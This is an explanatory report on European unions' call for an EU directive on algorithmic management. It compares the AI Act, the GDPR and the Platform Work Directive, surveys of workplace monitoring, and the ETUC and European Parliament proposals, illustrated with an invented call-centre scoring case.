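# UNI Europa's call for an EU directive on algorithmic management and AI at work

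## What is UNI Europa asking for, and who else is asking?

UNI Europa, the European federation of service-sector trade unions, wants binding European Union (EU) rules on algorithmic management, the use of software to do or support managers' tasks such as assigning, monitoring and evaluating work. The rules would protect workers in every sector, going further than current EU law. The AI Act, the EU's 2024 regulation on AI systems, treats many uses in employment as high-risk but covers only software that counts as AI. The Platform Work Directive, also of 2024, has a chapter on algorithmic management that applies only to work through digital platforms such as Uber. The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC), to which UNI Europa belongs, has taken up the demand and called for a dedicated directive.

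### Algorithmic management, with and without AI

*Algorithmic management is already part of everyday working life* (Finunions, 2026), from the Finnish unions' Brussels office, describes algorithmic management as software that can track how fast people work, share out tasks, draw up the rota and assess the results. Researchers define it differently. In *Algorithmic management in European workplaces*, Eurofound counted employees who said that a computer program allocates their tasks, sets their hours or monitors their performance, and warned that this was a simplification. A study for the European Commission, the EU's executive, covered a wider range of uses. Inside Privacy lists them in *European Parliament Committee Recommends Commission to Propose EU Directive on Algorithmic Management*, from recruitment through "nudging" people on how to do a task to rewarding and dismissing them.

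In shops, one such tool is predictive scheduling, where software forecasts how busy a store will be and sets shifts to match. UNI Europa's *How to negotiate the algorithm in retail?* (2025) lists it among the practices that led to a two-year union project, which ended in June 2025. Unions most readily cite Amazon's warehouses, where digital systems measure each worker's pace in detail. In offices and restaurants, UNI Europa (2024) found similar tools at every stage of employment, from hiring and training to productivity tracking.

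Pannini and Benassi (2026) surveyed call centres in British telecoms and finance for *AI Now Scores Every Call, and Workers Cannot See the Rules*. They found that 81.3 per cent of respondents worked under constant voice recording, usually combined with sentiment analysis software, which infers mood from speech. Union representatives told them that the resulting scores could change variable pay by up to 40 per cent. Britain has left the EU, so a directive would not help those workers, but ETUC had the same kind of tool in mind when it first set out its demand. ETUC (2022) pointed out that a system that scores an agent's mood makes no allowance for an agent whose relative has just died.

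Software can do algorithmic management without AI, for example by following a fixed rule to schedule an extra cashier for every hundred expected customers. In *1 in 4 European workplaces make decisions with algorithms and AI* (Desmarais, 2025), Alessio Bertolini of the Oxford Internet Institute says the practice has existed in some form since the 1990s. Older programs follow "if-then" steps that a programmer can trace, but AI systems derive connections from data, and even their developers may be unable to explain a given output. ETUC wants a directive to cover both. It considers the presence of "real" AI irrelevant to whether rules are needed, though it accepts that the level of protection might vary with it.

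The definitions matter because the AI Act broadly leaves out software that only executes rules written by people, so an employer with a simple enough scheduler has no duties under it. Conversely, some AI at work isn't used to manage anyone, such as a chatbot that drafts letters for a bank clerk. Much of what service unions negotiate about AI (retraining, workload, lost jobs) concerns tools of that sort.

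### UNI Europa, ETUC and the instrument they want

UNI Europa is a Brussels-based federation of national unions that represents 7 million service workers in 50 countries. Its "about" page gives the number of member unions as 272, while a 2025 version of its home page gives 242. The sectors include commerce, banking and insurance, post and logistics, and information and communications technology. mediarte's *UNI Europa* also lists private care, cleaning and security, hairdressing, gaming, professional sport and temporary agency work. This membership gives the federation an obvious reason to find the Platform Work Directive too narrow, since a law for couriers and drivers does not cover most cashiers, bank clerks and call-centre agents.

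UNI Europa is the European arm of UNI Global Union, which represents about 20 million service workers worldwide. ETUC, by contrast, spans all sectors, and its affiliates are national union confederations and European federations. It claims to represent 45 million workers and is one of the "social partners", the organisations of employers and unions that the Commission must consult before it proposes social legislation. Oliver Roethig, who has led UNI Europa since May 2011, sits on ETUC's Executive Committee, according to Bruegel's *Oliver Roethig*. UNI Europa thus has a voice in ETUC's resolutions, but ETUC writes them for all its affiliates, including unions of metalworkers and civil servants.

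A directive is an EU law that sets aims or minimum standards, which each member state must then write into national law, whereas a regulation such as the AI Act applies directly. A directive therefore lets countries fit the rules to their own systems of works councils or sectoral bargaining, but they can be late in doing so. Governments had until 2 December 2026 to write the Platform Work Directive into national law, and two days before the deadline Human Rights Watch, in *EU* (2026), was still urging them to adopt the laws needed.

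### Why Article 153

The EU can legislate only where its treaties give it the power, so anyone proposing a new law has to say which article would support it. ETUC names Article 153 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which covers working conditions, health and safety, and the information and consultation of workers. The article allows the EU to set minimum requirements by directive, and member states may keep or introduce stricter ones.

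The AI Act rests mainly on Article 114, which is for harmonising national rules in the single market and excludes provisions on the rights and interests of employees. ETUC therefore concluded that the AI Act could never adequately protect workers. A single-market law treats an AI system as a product, with duties for the seller and information for the buyer, who in a workplace is the employer. ETUC could have accepted a law limited to product safety, but it objected that the Commission's draft also governed the use of AI and was meant to stop member states from adding their own restrictions. National laws that give works councils a say over new technology might then have breached EU law.

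ETUC was writing about the draft AI Act. Its last concern is now much weaker, because the final Act allows the EU and its member states to keep or adopt rules more favourable to workers. The first part of its argument still holds, that the single-market article is the wrong legal basis for giving people new rights as workers.

Article 153 is also limited, because it excludes pay and the right of association. An EU law based on it could require a call centre to explain an agent's score, but could hardly decide how the score affects wages. National governments must agree unanimously to rules on the collective representation of workers, including co-determination (a right to decide jointly with the employer). ETUC wants employers to monitor staff by algorithm only where unions or workers' representatives have agreed to it. Such a rule comes close to co-determination, so including it would make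 a directive easier for a single government to block.

The Platform Work Directive is a precedent for the general approach, since it combines Article 153 with Article 16, on data protection. The European Parliament cited the same two articles in *Digitalisation, artificial intelligence and algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025), when it asked the Commission to propose a law.

### From bargaining to legislation, 2019 to 2026

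Before it called for a directive, UNI Europa replied to the Commission's consultation on ethics guidelines for AI, which a group of experts had drafted in 2018. By UNI Europa's account at the time, the reply stressed collective agreements at all levels. UNI Europa's section for information and communications technology and related services (ICTS) issued a fuller statement in November 2019. In it, UNI Europa (2019) favoured a "humans-in-command" approach, in which people keep control of all technology, and wanted unions involved before an employer makes the final decision to install a system. It also wanted companies to set up councils of workers and managers to check algorithms and data handling.

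Most of this was a programme for negotiators, but some of it concerned the law. UNI Europa saw a "huge gap" in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's law on personal data, because it does not make management accountable to the workforce as a group. It also asked lawmakers to update existing rules so that responsibility for AI decisions would be clear. In *Shaping the new world of work*, UNI Europa's announcement of the paper, Roethig called collective bargaining the best way to put employees at the centre, especially when unions bargain for a whole sector. Speakers at a later webinar took the same position. In UNI Europa's *Motion 2*, Andrew Pakes of the British union Prospect objects that the GDPR protects privacy person by person, when workers need collective protection as well.

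In 2021 the Commission proposed both the AI Act and the Platform Work Directive, and the debate moved to legislation. In March 2022 the European Parliament's special committee on AI (AIDA) voted 25 to 2, with 6 abstentions, to adopt a report that asked for a legislative initiative on AI in the workplace. UNI Europa wrote in *AIDA Committee calls for legislative initiative on AI at work* (2022) that the request "shows the way forward", and asked lawmakers to build the committee's recommendations into the AI Act, which they were then negotiating. So UNI Europa still hoped that the AI Act itself could protect workers.

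By the end of 2022, ETUC had given up on the AI Act, which was still being negotiated. On 6 December its Executive Committee adopted the resolution for a directive under Article 153. One of its best arguments drew on the Commission's own platform proposal. ETUC reasoned that if workers need transparency and a say when an app manages them, so do workers in the warehouses of large online retailers, where such systems are widely used. The resolution contains most of what the unions have asked for since, including impact assessments before a system goes live, outside experts at the employer's expense, and a ban on fully automated decisions about someone's employment.

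UNI Europa issued its own call on 15 March 2024, the week Parliament approved the AI Act and EU leaders agreed on the final text of the Platform Work Directive. Roethig described both laws as a step in the right direction and said that the next Commission "must now deliver an AI Act for the workplace". This worked well as a slogan but was loose as a legal description, because ETUC's whole case was that a law built like the AI Act could not protect workers. UNI Europa published the call with a survey of its affiliates' bargaining on AI, and Roethig presented stronger bargaining and better regulation as two parts of one demand.

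ETUC's Executive Committee met on 4 and 5 March 2025 and repeated the 2022 call, according to ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence for Workers, Not Just for Profit* (2025). The Platform Work Directive was law by then, and ETUC considered its chapter on algorithmic management a strong foundation for rules covering all workplaces. UNI Europa held its conference in Belfast three weeks later. UNI Global Union's *6th UNI Europa Conference closes with powerful call to defend democracy* reports that delegates wanted human supervision of AI-driven decisions and that an Italian delegate asked for binding European legislation, though the delegate's example was copyright in the entertainment industry rather than algorithmic management.

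The clearest evidence that UNI Europa backs a *directive*, rather than EU rules in general, comes from ETUC. In ETUC's *The EU needs a Dedicated Directive on Algorithmic Management and AI* (2025), a letter to members of the European Parliament dated 13 October, Deputy General Secretary Isabelle Schömann wrote that the confederation was making the demand "at unanimity" of its national confederations and European federations, which include UNI Europa. Later that month, however, Tea Jarc, ETUC's confederal secretary, told Desmarais that a separate directive was the ideal but that amendments to the Platform Work Directive could also achieve the aim.

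In 2026 UNI Europa was again putting bargaining first. Around 200 union leaders from its ICTS section were due to meet in Copenhagen in April for a conference under the motto "Real Say, More Pay". The announcement, which the Irish union CWU republished as *European ICT trade unions set strategic course on AI*, quoted Roethig as saying: "Legislation alone cannot keep pace with technological change". Roethig added that collective agreements could regulate technology on the ground. Daniel Hügli, the section's president, said good jobs required regulation as well as bargaining. On 26 November David Espinosa Gutiérrez, UNI Europa's director of politics and EU affairs, told Finunions that the Platform Work Directive gives platform workers good safeguards, but "we need common rules for all sectors".

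The two organisations' statements differ mostly in emphasis. Roethig and Espinosa Gutiérrez describe the result they want and leave the legal form open, whereas ETUC specifies the instrument, the treaty article and the scope. UNI Europa treats law chiefly as a support for negotiation. Espinosa Gutiérrez argues that without access to information, unions have nothing to negotiate with. ETUC also wants stronger bargaining, which in 2022 it called the key element of the directive, but it adds a longer list of individual rights and prohibitions.

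Unions describe human control of algorithms in similar phrases, but they do not always give that control to the same people. UNI Europa wrote "humans-in-command" in 2019. ETUC wrote "human-in-command" in 2022, "human-in-control" in March 2025, and "human in command" again that November in its list of demands, *Quality Jobs Act* (2025). Alex Sirieys of the French union FO told UNI Europa's webinar that *managements* must be able to overrule the algorithm, while under the November 2025 list *workers* may challenge and overturn its decisions. A manager's power to ignore a score is legally different from an employee's right to have it struck out, and a directive would have to define both.

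### Who else is asking

Support extends beyond the service unions. industriAll Europe, the federation for manufacturing, mining and energy workers, supports ETUC's call for a dedicated directive within the Quality Jobs Act, the Commission's planned initiative on working conditions. The *Quality Jobs Roadmap* from CESI, a smaller union confederation outside ETUC, calls for an "ambitious and enforceable framework" with algorithmic management among its priorities, but does not insist on a directive for that subject alone.

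The European Economic and Social Committee (EESC), an advisory body of employers, unions and civil-society groups, has called for an "ad hoc EU legal instrument" to enforce social dialogue on AI at work and to widen the platform rules. The committee adopts opinions by majority vote, so its employer members may not support this one. The Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, a German foundation close to the Social Democrats, has worked with UNI Europa on research and on a joint conference, *The Future of Quality Jobs and Workplace AI*, which included business representatives.

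Academic labour lawyers have made a similar case. In *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table*, Aloisi and De Stefano (2026) want the Quality Jobs Act to set a common floor of rights. Like UNI Europa, they think employers should have to bargain over a system's introduction and design, because workers who hear about it only shortly before installation have no real influence. De Stefano is connected to the campaign, having been billed as a keynote speaker for UNI Europa's Copenhagen conference, but has also advised the European Parliament and the OECD.

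## Why do the unions say that existing laws and collective agreements are not enough?

Software already manages a sizeable minority of European workers. In its 2026 report, Eurofound, the EU agency that studies working conditions, found that a computer program monitors the performance of 19 per cent of employees, allocates tasks to 18 per cent and sets the working hours of 10 per cent. Finance and information and communications, two sectors that UNI Europa organises, have some of the highest shares.

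A study for the European Parliament used the same 2024 survey as Eurofound but reported a much higher figure, finding that algorithmic management affects 42.3 per cent of EU workers. The study probably included people who reported slight use. Eurofound's *A new world of work*, an earlier summary covering all workers, counted only people who said a program did these things "to a large or some extent", and reported shares of 17, 16 and 10 per cent. Those shares add up to 43 per cent, so the study could have reached 42.3 per cent on that basis only if almost nobody was subject to two functions at once.

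EUbusiness' *42 per cent of smaller European companies use AI* (2026) reports an unrelated 42 per cent, published in October 2026. This is the share of small, medium-sized and "mid-cap" companies that told a Eurobarometer poll they use AI *or* algorithmic management. Their most common use is customer service, which need not involve managing anyone. The Brussels Times' *EU firms embrace AI tools, but trust in workforce decisions falters* (2026) adds that 36 per cent of the companies using such tools monitor performance with them, which works out at about 15 per cent of all the companies surveyed.

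Commission researchers Gonzalez Vazquez, Fernandez Macias and colleagues (2025) ran the largest of these surveys, with 70,316 respondents. In *Digital Monitoring, Algorithmic Management and the Platformisation of Work in Europe*, they found that software automatically allocates working time for 24 per cent of workers, more than twice Eurofound's figure for hours.

| Survey | What it counted | Share |
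|---|---|---|
| Eurofound, 2024 data | Employees whose performance a program monitors | 19% |
| European Parliament study, same data | Workers affected by algorithmic management | 42.3% |
| Special Eurobarometer, 2024 | Workers who report its use at their workplace | 51.3% |
| Gonzalez Vazquez and colleagues, 2024–25 | Workers whose hours are digitally monitored | 37% |
| EU safety agency (EU-OSHA), 2024 | Firms that use it | 14.5% |
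| OECD, 2024 | Firms in four EU countries with at least one tool | 79% |
| Flash Eurobarometer, 2026 | Smaller firms using AI or algorithmic management | 42% |

The measured share of firms using algorithmic management depends heavily on how the survey question is worded. In Germany it is 16.5 per cent according to EU-OSHA and 78 per cent according to the OECD, which asked about any software that partly or fully automates a manager's task. Anyone arguing for a directive would do best to rely on Eurofound's low figures, since even those cover nearly one employee in five.

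### What harm goes with it

Employees managed by software report more work, more time pressure and more emotional demands, according to Eurofound. They are also more likely to suffer job strain, in which a job's demands exceed the resources, such as autonomy and support, that help a person cope. The link with strain is strongest for automated scheduling and performance monitoring. Among people already under job strain, monitoring is also associated with more exhaustion and work-family conflict, though Eurofound considers this added effect small. Automated task allocation does not change the effects of strain.

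These associations do not prove that the software causes the harm, because employers may buy monitoring tools for target-driven jobs that were already stressful. Other research suggests that the effects depend largely on the type of system and the country. Gonzalez Vazquez and colleagues found more stress and less autonomy among the 7 per cent of workers whom software both physically tracks and directs, mostly in sectors such as logistics and mining. They found no significant harm among the 9 per cent whose computer activity is monitored and evaluated by software, typically in finance and insurance.

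A later paper from the same research programme, *Job quality and the platformisation of regular work* (Mariscal De Gante Martin, Gonzalez Vazquez and Fernandez Macias, 2026), found the negative links almost exclusively in Central and Eastern member states. It argues that labour market institutions protect workers elsewhere. If this is right, unions can say that workers need the protections found in western countries, but employers can say that those countries manage without a directive.

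Unions have more direct testimony from an international survey of Amazon employees published in 2023 and cited by Finunions, in which 51 per cent said that monitoring had harmed their physical health and 57 per cent their mental health. UNI Global Union published the survey, which covers only one, unusually intensive employer. In its January reply to the Commission's consultation on the Quality Jobs Act, ETUC (2026) also described Britain's exam-grading algorithm of 2020, the Dutch childcare-benefit scandal, a French tax system that looks for swimming pools and a Serbian welfare database. All four show what can go wrong when staff cannot correct a machine, but they are weaker evidence because none involves an employer using software to manage its workforce.

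### What four laws give an ordinary employee

Suppose that software scores a bank's call-centre agent, that the score falls without explanation, and that the agent loses shifts and eventually the job.

The AI Act classes AI systems that evaluate workers' performance as high-risk, along with those used for recruitment, promotion, dismissal and some kinds of task allocation (Annex III, point 4). Under Article 26, the bank is a "deployer", an organisation that uses an AI system, whether or not it built the system. It would have to inform the agent and the workers' representatives before using the system, and assign oversight to someone with the necessary competence, training and authority. Article 86 would let the agent ask what part the system played in a decision that seriously harmed them.

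The agent would still have no say in whether or how the bank uses the system, because the AI Act requires employers to inform workers but not to consult them. Article 27 requires some deployers to assess the effect on fundamental rights, but it does not cover most private employers. If the bank replaced its AI with a fixed formula, these duties would probably no longer apply, because the system would fall outside the definition of AI in Article 3.

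In addition, the "digital omnibus", a package of amendments that the Commission proposed in November 2025 to simplify EU digital law, postponed the high-risk rules, which were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Pannini and Benassi give December 2027 as the new date for human oversight of algorithmic management. For now, the agent's main protection under the Act is Article 5, which since February 2025 has banned systems that infer employees' emotions from biometric data such as the voice, except for medical or safety reasons. ETUC complains that other biometric recognition at work remains legal and is hard to distinguish from emotion recognition.

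Article 6(3) lets a provider decide that a system on the high-risk list poses no significant risk, for example because it only does preparatory work. ETUC also objected to the draft omnibus's proposal to remove the provider's duty to register such a system, which would make these decisions harder for outsiders to check.

Article 85 of the Act allows anyone to complain to a market surveillance authority, and Article 99 provides for fines on deployers that neglect their duties. ETUC therefore overstates the problem when it writes that the protection of workers under the Act is "not enforceable at all". The better criticism is that market surveillance authorities specialise in products, and the Act gives labour inspectors no role in overseeing how employers use those products.

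The GDPR already applies in full, to simple software as well as AI. Articles 13 to 15 entitle the agent to know what personal data the bank processes and to obtain a copy. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based *solely* on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. Exceptions include explicit consent, but the European Parliament considers it highly unlikely that an employee can freely give consent to an employer.

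Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, which weakens the agent's case. EUbusiness reports that in the October 2026 Eurobarometer, 90 per cent of companies said that people take the decisions, and only 2 per cent of decisions were fully automated. If a supervisor approves the dismissal after a glance at the score, the bank will argue that Article 22 does not apply. The EU's Court of Justice limited that argument in 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, when it ruled that producing a score can itself be the automated decision if whoever receives it "draws strongly" on it. That reasoning may well help employees too, but the agent might have to go to court to find out.

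Aloisi and De Stefano see a deeper limit to data protection law, since an employer can handle data lawfully and still impose unreasonable targets or unfair shifts. *Towards a quality jobs act*, Pape's briefing for members of the European Parliament, notes that the GDPR is open to interpretation on when an employer may monitor staff. Article 88 of the GDPR lets countries and collective agreements add more specific rules for employment. According to ETUC, several countries have done so, which leaves protection uneven across the EU.

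The Platform Work Directive would protect a courier with the same problem far better. Article 7 forbids platforms to process data on workers' emotional state, their private conversations or anything they do while off duty. Article 10 requires a human to make any decision to suspend or close an account, and Article 11 lets the courier demand written reasons and a review, with an answer within two weeks. Article 13 requires platforms to inform and consult workers' representatives about automated systems, and larger platforms must pay for an expert to help the representatives.

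None of this applies to the call-centre agent at a bank, because a bank isn't a digital labour platform. ETUC argues that other workers need the same safeguards, and this is now the unions' most convincing legal argument. EU governments have already accepted these safeguards for platform workers, and it is hard to see why a courier's score should need human review if a cashier's doesn't.

**The 2002 directive on information and consultation** (Directive 2002/14/EC) requires employers to inform and consult workers' representatives on decisions likely to lead to substantial changes in work organisation or contracts (Article 4(2)(c)), with a view to reaching an agreement. Representatives cannot veto the decision. Each country chooses whether to apply the directive to companies with at least 50 employees or to establishments with at least 20, so many small firms are exempt.

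The directive doesn't mention software. ETUC argues that introducing an AI system to manage staff is a substantial change under Article 4(2)(c), which would mean that larger employers already have to consult. An employer can reply that a new version of its scheduling program changes very little. The Parliament wants to settle the question with a rule that systems that directly affect pay, evaluation, tasks or hours count as a substantial change.

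The 1989 safety directive requires employers to prevent risks to health, including psychosocial ones. It applies whatever technology an employer uses, but it has no specific provisions on surveillance or on software that sets the pace of work.

### Why not leave it to bargaining?

UNI Europa would like AI at work to be regulated mainly through collective agreements, but few unions in its own survey seem to have had one. Of the 148 union representatives surveyed in 32 countries, 42 per cent said that their union was bargaining on AI, and only about a fifth said that it had an agreement. The results date from March 2024 and are a rough guide at best, because the survey averaged fewer than five respondents per country and officials who care about AI may have been more likely to reply. The survey counted representatives, so it does not show how many workers the agreements cover.

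Unions in Spain and Italy have since signed a wave of agreements on AI. In both countries, negotiators could build on national law. Since 2021, Spain's Workers' Statute has given works councils the right to know the parameters and rules behind algorithms that affect working conditions. Italy's 1970 Workers' Statute generally requires a union agreement or official authorisation before an employer installs equipment that can monitor staff remotely. This is consistent with UNI Europa's view that unions need information before they can negotiate, though it does not show that the laws produced the agreements.

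Elsewhere, unions often lack both information and skills. Tea Jarc of ETUC told Euronews (2025) that many unions do not have the expertise or capacity to deal with the subject. Pannini and Benassi found that employers in British call centres often consult representatives only after deciding to adopt a system, and give them little influence over its use in pay or discipline. Workers know even less. In a survey cited by the European Parliament, 18 per cent of employed people said they had received a detailed explanation of the digital technologies their employer uses, including their own rights.

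Collective bargaining also leaves out workers who have no one to bargain for them. The study for the Parliament found that 47 per cent of workers in establishments with a union or safety representative were subject to algorithmic management, compared with 32 per cent in those without. The study suggests this is because larger workplaces are more likely to have both representatives and algorithmic management. The second figure matters more for the unions' argument, because a company agreement is unlikely to cover that 32 per cent.

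Even an agreement reached at EU level may not be legally binding. Unions and central government employers have signed a European agreement on digitalisation, and according to ETUC both sides have asked the EU to make it binding. Private employers have not shown similar interest.

### What employers object to

Bitkom, the German digital industry's association, asked the Parliament to reject its employment committee's report calling for a law on algorithmic management. According to Pape's summary, BusinessEurope, the main European employers' federation, considers job quality in Europe generally good and warns that excessive regulation could harm competitiveness and undermine social dialogue. ETUC answers that legislation should strengthen bargaining, as the Platform Work Directive does by giving representatives information and access to experts.

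The worry that a new directive would overlap with existing law is fair. A bank that scores its agents with AI could face separate assessments under the GDPR, safety law and the directive, each with its own paperwork. ETUC argues that the AI Act and the GDPR serve other purposes, product safety and data protection, and set no enforceable labour standards for algorithms. That may be true, but the bank could still have to answer the same question three times. Careful drafting could prevent this. Where the AI Act requires a fundamental-rights assessment, for example, Article 27 lets deployers build on one they have already done under the GDPR. The Parliament has asked for a proposal that avoids overlapping instruments.

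The cost of new rules would fall hardest on small firms. According to the Parliament's resolution, 64 per cent of small and medium-sized enterprises call regulatory obstacles or administrative burdens their biggest problem. According to the study for the Parliament, a new law would bring compliance costs, but these should be lower than if the EU amended several older directives, which would also affect companies that use no such software. It adds that common rules would spare firms from adapting to different national ones. In the October 2026 Eurobarometer, 49 per cent of companies named legal uncertainty as a barrier to using these tools. Employers can read that as a complaint about too many rules and unions can read it as a request for clearer ones, and the published figures don't show which reading is right.

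The Commission has some sympathy with the view that existing laws should be enforced first. According to Agence Europe's *Algorithmic management at work*, it told the Parliament that it would consider the need to focus on implementing existing protections and, "where necessary", targeted additions. ETUC also wants better enforcement, but says enforcement alone cannot solve the problem because neither the AI Act nor the GDPR was designed for the workplace.

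Employers are right that existing law already covers some of the gaps. The GDPR requires openness about personal data, but only 12 per cent of workers in a Eurobarometer survey that ETUC cites said they had been given access to theirs. Some of the others may never have asked, and a new right of access would do little for people who don't use the one they have. Employers must also already assess the risk of stress caused by monitoring. The study for the Parliament attributes part of the problem to divided responsibility, because data protection, market surveillance, labour and safety authorities each enforce their own rules and rarely coordinate. A directive that gave the same authorities a fifth set of duties could make this worse.

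Enforcement can't close other gaps, because they are in the law itself. The 2002 directive doesn't require a shop with ten employees to consult them, the AI Act doesn't cover fixed formulas, and the Platform Work Directive guarantees human review to couriers but not to cashiers. EU lawmakers also chose to delay the AI Act's high-risk rules, which weakens the advice to enforce existing law first, because part of that law will not apply for another year.

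Larger firms arguably already have a duty to consult workers about new software, but the 2002 directive doesn't mention software, so employers can dispute that duty each time they install a new system. The EU could settle the point with a short amendment instead of a new law.

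## What rights would workers get, and would they work?

A short amendment could settle when employers must consult, but the unions want more than consultation. ETUC's fullest list of demands is still its December 2022 resolution, which it restated more briefly in 2025 and 2026. The European Parliament set out its own list in an annex to its December 2025 resolution, advising the Commission on what a proposal should contain. The two lists overlap a good deal and differ mostly over who makes the final decision.

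| Issue | ETUC | European Parliament |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Representatives get full access to data and system information | Workers and representatives get a general description |
| New monitoring software | Only with a collective agreement | Consultation, then the employer decides |
| Disputed decisions | Workers can overturn them | Workers can ask for a human review |
| Ordinary performance monitoring | Banned unless agreed | Allowed |
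| Outside experts | Employer pays | No payer named |

### Information

Workers can't challenge a score if they don't know what the software measured. In a Eurobarometer survey cited by ETUC, only 6 per cent of employed people said their employer had given them the results of its automated analysis.

ETUC wants employers to tell workers in plain language what a system does, what data it uses and what its consequences are. Workers' representatives would learn much more, including what data the developer trained the system on, who can see workers' data, how long the employer keeps it and whether the system will make jobs more stressful.

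The European Parliament wants employers to give this information in writing by an employee's first day, before any change that substantially affects working conditions, and whenever workers or their representatives ask. Job applicants would get it when they apply. It would cover the system's purpose, its effect on working conditions, the types of data and the arrangements for human oversight. But the explanation of how the system works need only be "general", and limited to what workers need to do their jobs, understand the system's influence and use their rights. An employer could plausibly claim to meet that standard by writing that the software assesses "call quality", without saying how much each part of a call counts.

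### Consultation or agreement

Because employers have power over workers, ETUC doesn't consider an individual worker's consent enough to justify using these systems. In 2022 it asked the EU to ban algorithmic monitoring unless the employer can prove a justified interest and has an agreement with a union or workers' representatives. Requiring that agreement would amount to a veto over monitoring software. For all systems, ETUC wanted unions and workers' representatives involved early, ideally during the software's design. It also wanted employers to assess the effects on working conditions, fundamental rights and equality together with the representatives, before introducing a system and regularly afterwards.

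ETUC has since softened its wording, though it has never withdrawn the 2022 demand. In March 2025 it asked that employers involve unions and "ensure the possibility for negotiated solutions", which is much weaker than a duty to agree. In January 2026 it wanted companies to set up a structure for workers and managers to discuss the introduction of AI.

The European Parliament asks only for consultation. Employers would have to discuss the likely effects on workload, pay, safety and bias, among other things, but could then go ahead even if workers' representatives objected. The recommendation refers to the "deployment and use" of a system, not its purchase, so an employer might sign a contract before consulting them.

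Parliament would let countries keep stronger rules. A German employer with a works council would still need its agreement before using technology to monitor performance, but workers elsewhere would not gain that power. Parliament's version is easier to pass, however, because it leaves out co-determination, which would need unanimous approval from member states.

### Human oversight

ETUC and the European Parliament agree that software alone should not decide whether someone keeps their job. ETUC would ban fully automated decisions that affect the employment relationship, and a manager could not justify a decision by citing the software's result alone. Parliament wants a human to make every decision on hiring, dismissal, contract renewal, discipline or a change in pay. Employers would also have to name the people who oversee each system and give them the authority to override it. Workers could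 demand a spoken or written explanation of any decision about their tasks, evaluation, hours, pay or discipline that software made or substantially influenced.

The remedy is weaker than the right to an explanation. Under Parliament's text, workers could ask for a review if they believed a decision had infringed their rights. If the review confirmed an infringement, the employer would have to remedy it, if appropriate by changing or withdrawing the system, and pay adequate compensation. But a low score for a well-handled call may be unfair without infringing any right.

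ETUC's demand that workers be able to "challenge and overturn" decisions would cover an unfair score, but it leaves open what happens when the manager stands by the score. If the worker's view always prevailed, no employer could use scores. In 2022 ETUC called for independent review and complaints mechanisms, which may settle such disputes, but it didn't describe how they would work.

### Bans and safety duties

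ETUC considers some uses of software, such as predicting whether a worker will join a union, too dangerous to allow at work even with safeguards. It also wants to stop employers collecting data on workers' emotions, private conversations and time off. The European Parliament agrees, and would add to the list biometric data and any data the GDPR treats as especially sensitive, such as health and ethnic origin.

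Taken literally, Parliament's ban is too broad. Parliament also expects employers to detect and correct bias, but an employer would need data on ethnic origin to check whether its software marks down workers of a particular ethnic origin. A directive would need an exception for such checks.

Parliament would not ban ordinary performance monitoring. ETUC wants to go further too, through a separate directive on psychosocial risks. Its *Blueprint to deliver quality jobs* proposes banning digital surveillance, individual productivity rankings and performance league tables.

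There is some evidence against rankings. *AI feedback helped some customer service agents in a workplace study* (Nordqvist, 2026) describes an experiment with support staff at a US software company. Agents who chose to consult frequent AI feedback improved on a performance measure, but they improved less when the feedback compared them with colleagues. The agents who sought feedback may already have been keener to improve, so the benefit might not extend to everyone. Still, the comparison does not appear to have helped the employer. Earlier research by Partnership on AI, a non-profit, found that workers who received AI feedback as coaching could adopt the suggestions that made sense to them. When managers used the feedback to evaluate people, much of the context was lost.

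ETUC and the European Parliament both want employers to assess a system's safety risks before they start using it. Parliament wants them to do this with workers' representatives and to include psychosocial risks and undue pressure. Unlike the AI Act, Parliament's proposal would also give labour inspectorates the job of checking these systems and the right to request information about them.

In January 2026 ETUC asked for mechanisms to share the profits from AI with workers, for example through higher wages or shorter hours at the same pay. Parliament's list does not include this demand. Since Article 153 excludes pay, a directive could do little about wages.

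### An illustration: scoring calls in a contact centre

This example is an invented call centre in an EU country, with details taken from Pannini and Benassi's study of call centres in Britain, where an EU directive would not apply. Supervisors used to listen to a sample of each agent's calls. Management now wants software that scores every call, and the score will affect variable pay. British union representatives reported swings in variable pay of up to 40 per cent. For an agent who normally gets €300 a month in variable pay, a swing that large would be €120.

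Before the purchase, the vendor assures staff that the software analyses only the technical content of calls. Under Parliament's rules, the representatives could ask how the centre will prevent the software from penalising agents for their accents or neurodivergence, and could propose a trial period in which scores don't affect pay. Management would have to discuss this but could refuse, and might already have signed the contract. Under ETUC's 2022 rules, the representatives could bring in an expert at the employer's expense and withhold their agreement until they got the trial.

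Both sets of rules would forbid software that infers the agents' moods. The AI Act already bans inferring emotions from the voice, but that ban might not cover a tool that works from a written transcript. It is less clear whether the rules would forbid software that rates only the customer's mood, because Parliament's ban covers data about workers.

Once the system is running, the representatives notice that several agents with strong accents have low scores. Parliament would let them request a review of the whole system if they have a "justified concern" about bias. Comparing scores across the workforce would help them show this. ETUC's right of full access should allow that comparison, but Parliament's right to a general description might not.

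If one agent's score then drops and the agent loses €120 in pay, Parliament's rules would let the agent ask why and require the centre to give a comprehensible answer within a reasonable time. A manager would also have to make the decision to cut the pay. Suppose the reviewer listens to the worst-scoring call and hears a customer shouting about a bill while the agent stays polite. The reviewer could override the score, but the centre's duty to repay the money would be clear only if the cut had infringed the agent's rights. ETUC's rules would probably let the agent have the score overturned because it was wrong.

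### Would the rights make a difference?

Pannini and Benassi surveyed more than 700 workers in November 2025 and interviewed union representatives from eight call centres. Some workers reported that their scores fell after the software arrived. They could not see the scoring criteria, so they did not know why they had lost points or how to improve. Many managers also seemed to know little about how the algorithms worked.

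Some of the centres let agents ask a manager to review a badly scored call, while in others this was difficult. Workers appeared to feel less negative about the software where they could challenge scores more easily and a manager could correct mistakes. This is modest support for a right to human review, since it shows how fair people think the system is but doesn't show whether the scores became more accurate. Centres that offer a review may also be better managed in other ways.

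The study found that consultation came late. A directive that requires consultation before deployment but not before purchase could easily allow the same delay.

Better-timed consultation might help employers too. Milanez's *Exploring win-win outcomes of algorithmic management* reports a laboratory experiment for the OECD with workers at three German manufacturing firms. The experiment used a simulated algorithmic management system whose design could be changed to affect both productivity and job quality. Workers, managers and works council representatives agreed on a design that they believed would keep the productivity gains and improve jobs.

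The result was the participants' judgement of a simulation, and Milanez calls for further research with more participants, sectors and countries. Aloisi and De Stefano go too far in presenting it as evidence that consultation preserved productivity and improved jobs. German managers also know that a works council can refuse monitoring software, which gives them a reason to compromise. The experiment may therefore be better evidence for ETUC's model than for Parliament's.

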